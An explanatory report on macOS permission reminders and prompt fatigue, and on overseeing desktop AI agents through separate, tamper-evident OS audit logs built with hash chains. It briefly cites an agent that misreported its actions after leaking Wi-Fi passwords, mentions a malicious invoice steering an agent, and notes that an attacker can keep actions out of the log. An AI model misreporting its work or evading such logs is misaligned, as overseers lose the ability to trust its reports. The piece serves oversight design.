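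In its release notes for macOS 15.1, Apple said that people would see fewer dialogs if they regularly used an app whose risks they had already accepted. MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) quotes the wording, which doesn't specify how often the dialogs would appear. Apple also gave organizations, but not other users, a way to turn off the reminders on Macs they manage.

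The complaints were partly about volume. Matt Birchler, quoted by Tsai, counted 16 reminders a month, arriving at unpredictable times. If each came from a different app, the original weekly schedule would have produced:

16 × 52 ÷ 12 ≈ 69 reminders a month

Other complaints were about reminders that didn't fit the situation. One developer had Macs in a secure lab that were wiped and rebuilt several times a day, and the reminders kept appearing. The utility Default Folder X briefly takes a picture of a file dialog to hide its own work on that dialog, then discards the picture. Its users got the same warning about recording personal information as users of an app that streamed the whole screen.

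Developers couldn't avoid the reminder by updating their software, either. Apple attributed it to "deprecated content capture technologies" in its release notes, but *help with "App is Requesting to Bypass System Private Window Picker" alert* reports that it also appeared for a brand-new app that used ScreenCaptureKit, Apple's current interface. Switching to the picker would avoid the reminder but make more work for the user. Heer's *MacOS Should Permit People to Take Risks* (2024) points out that someone using a tool to copy a color from the screen would have to select the entire screen each time.

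#### Should a system keep asking?

The best argument for reminders is that they can reveal software the user doesn't know about. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, quoted by Heer, argued that without reminders an attacker or abusive partner could install a recording app, click through the first prompts and keep access for as long as the victim had the computer. A trusted app can also become untrustworthy after an update or a change of owner. Heer's example was Bartender, a popular utility for organizing the menu bar.

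Heer still thought the reminder was a poor answer, because it didn't show who the app's developer was or whether the developer had changed. A user whose app had just been sold to a dishonest company would see the same words as the month before. In TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly*, Adam Engst called the repeated prompts "bad for security". He thought nobody who had approved an app once would refuse it later because of the new wording, and that people would stop reading the prompts. Cunningham defended this request but shared some of this concern and disliked the combined effect of so many requests.

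Both sides may be right about different users. The reminder is valuable to someone who has never heard of the app but of little use to someone who opens it every morning. Apple's change in 15.1 roughly follows that distinction. But when an app like Bartender changes owners, its users are likely to be regular ones, so they would get fewer reminders just when they needed one.

Few measurements support either position, and the high approval rate Anthropic reported for its coding agent doesn't show whether people read the prompts. Apple seems to accept part of the criticism, since it cites "prompt fatigue" as a reason for consolidating website permissions on managed devices. Some users looked for ways to suppress the Sequoia reminders. One published method involved giving Terminal Full Disk Access, a much broader permission than the one the reminders covered.

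It isn't clear whether macOS 27 still follows the timing introduced in 15.1. Apple's newer controls require more effort from the user at the start. In the 27.3 beta, according to Tsai, to give an app unrestricted Full Disk Access a user has to click a red "OK" button for each type of data and then enter a password. Users can also make an app ask every time it needs access, which could mean a great many prompts if the app is an agent.

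Agent developers are unhappy with Apple's new alerts. Peter Steinberger, quoted by Tsai, had wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work on a Mac without "constant babysitting", but said Apple had responded with new, scarier ones that appeared even on a Mac with no data to protect. Heer worried that strong warnings become less effective when harmless software also triggers them, and gave the example of Unclack, which monitors the keyboard only to mute the microphone while the user types.

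A monthly reminder, like OpenClaw's time limit, might help with a forgotten permission but not with a malicious invoice that arrives while the permission is in effect.

### Recording who did what

An employee who was away while an agent acted has to rely on a record of what it did. Microsoft wants every action by a Windows agent to be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". The agent must produce a log of its activities, and Windows should be able to verify those activities with an audit log that reveals tampering.

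The agent's log can include a reason for an action, such as "entered 412.50 because that is the invoice total", while the log kept by Windows could record that the agent's account sent six keystrokes to the expense program at 10:42. If Windows also recorded a message leaving the mail program and that message is missing from the agent's log, the employee can investigate the discrepancy. Comparing the logs can't confirm that the agent's stated reason was the real one.

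The second log is needed because agents can misreport what they did. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one agent did so after sending out Wi-Fi passwords. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that users currently have to trust the agent's report or inspect the execution trace themselves.

Microsoft hasn't described how it would build the tamper-evident log in its statement of principles, but the requirement implies several things.

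1. Windows must be able to attribute each action. This is easiest when the agent has its own account. In the user's session, Windows would have to record injected input and accessibility requests separately from physical input, and its "hardware" label would be unreliable for any agent with UI Access.
2. A component outside the agent must write the log, and the agent must not be able to edit it.
3. Any later change must be detectable.
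4. The log must outlast the agent's account, which Microsoft Execution Containers remove when a job in an isolated session is finished.

The usual way to meet the third requirement is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some data, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers the latest entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Suppose the log has three entries and somebody alters the second to hide an email. The second fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does the third, which depends on it. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file could recompute both, so the system also has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the attacker can't change it, such as on the employer's server. Even then, the chain only reveals changes to what Windows recorded, so it can't reveal an action that an attacker kept from reaching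 the log.

It is harder to decide how much of the agent's activity to record. A click at (520, 280) is hard to interpret a week later without the name of the window and button. Saving every keystroke would put passwords in the log, and saving every screenshot would preserve any private chats on screen. A list of apps, windows and types of action would be safer to keep, but it might show that the agent sent a message without showing what the message said.

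Someone also has to read the record of an agent's actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives the example of an agent that selects museum tickets for the wrong day, a mistake the user can correct only after noticing it. The paper first studied how 12 people checked agents' traces, then tested three kinds of summary with another 12: a flowchart, citations and a summary of the task's specification. A tamper-evident log would need similar summaries, because a complete list of an afternoon's clicks is too long for most people to check.

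Existing records cover only part of an agent's activity. Windows 11's settings list recent screen captures, but not what an agent clicked. macOS 15.4 added TCC events to Endpoint Security, Apple's framework for security software, according to Tsai's *Posts Tagged "Transparency Consent and Control (TCC)"*. Since TCC manages permissions, those events presumably help an administrator learn what an app was allowed to do, but not which buttons it pressed.

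Records outside the computer can also attribute an action to the wrong party. If the employee signed in to the expense system in the agent's browser, that system will record the claim under the employee's name, even if Windows has logged every click under the agent's name.
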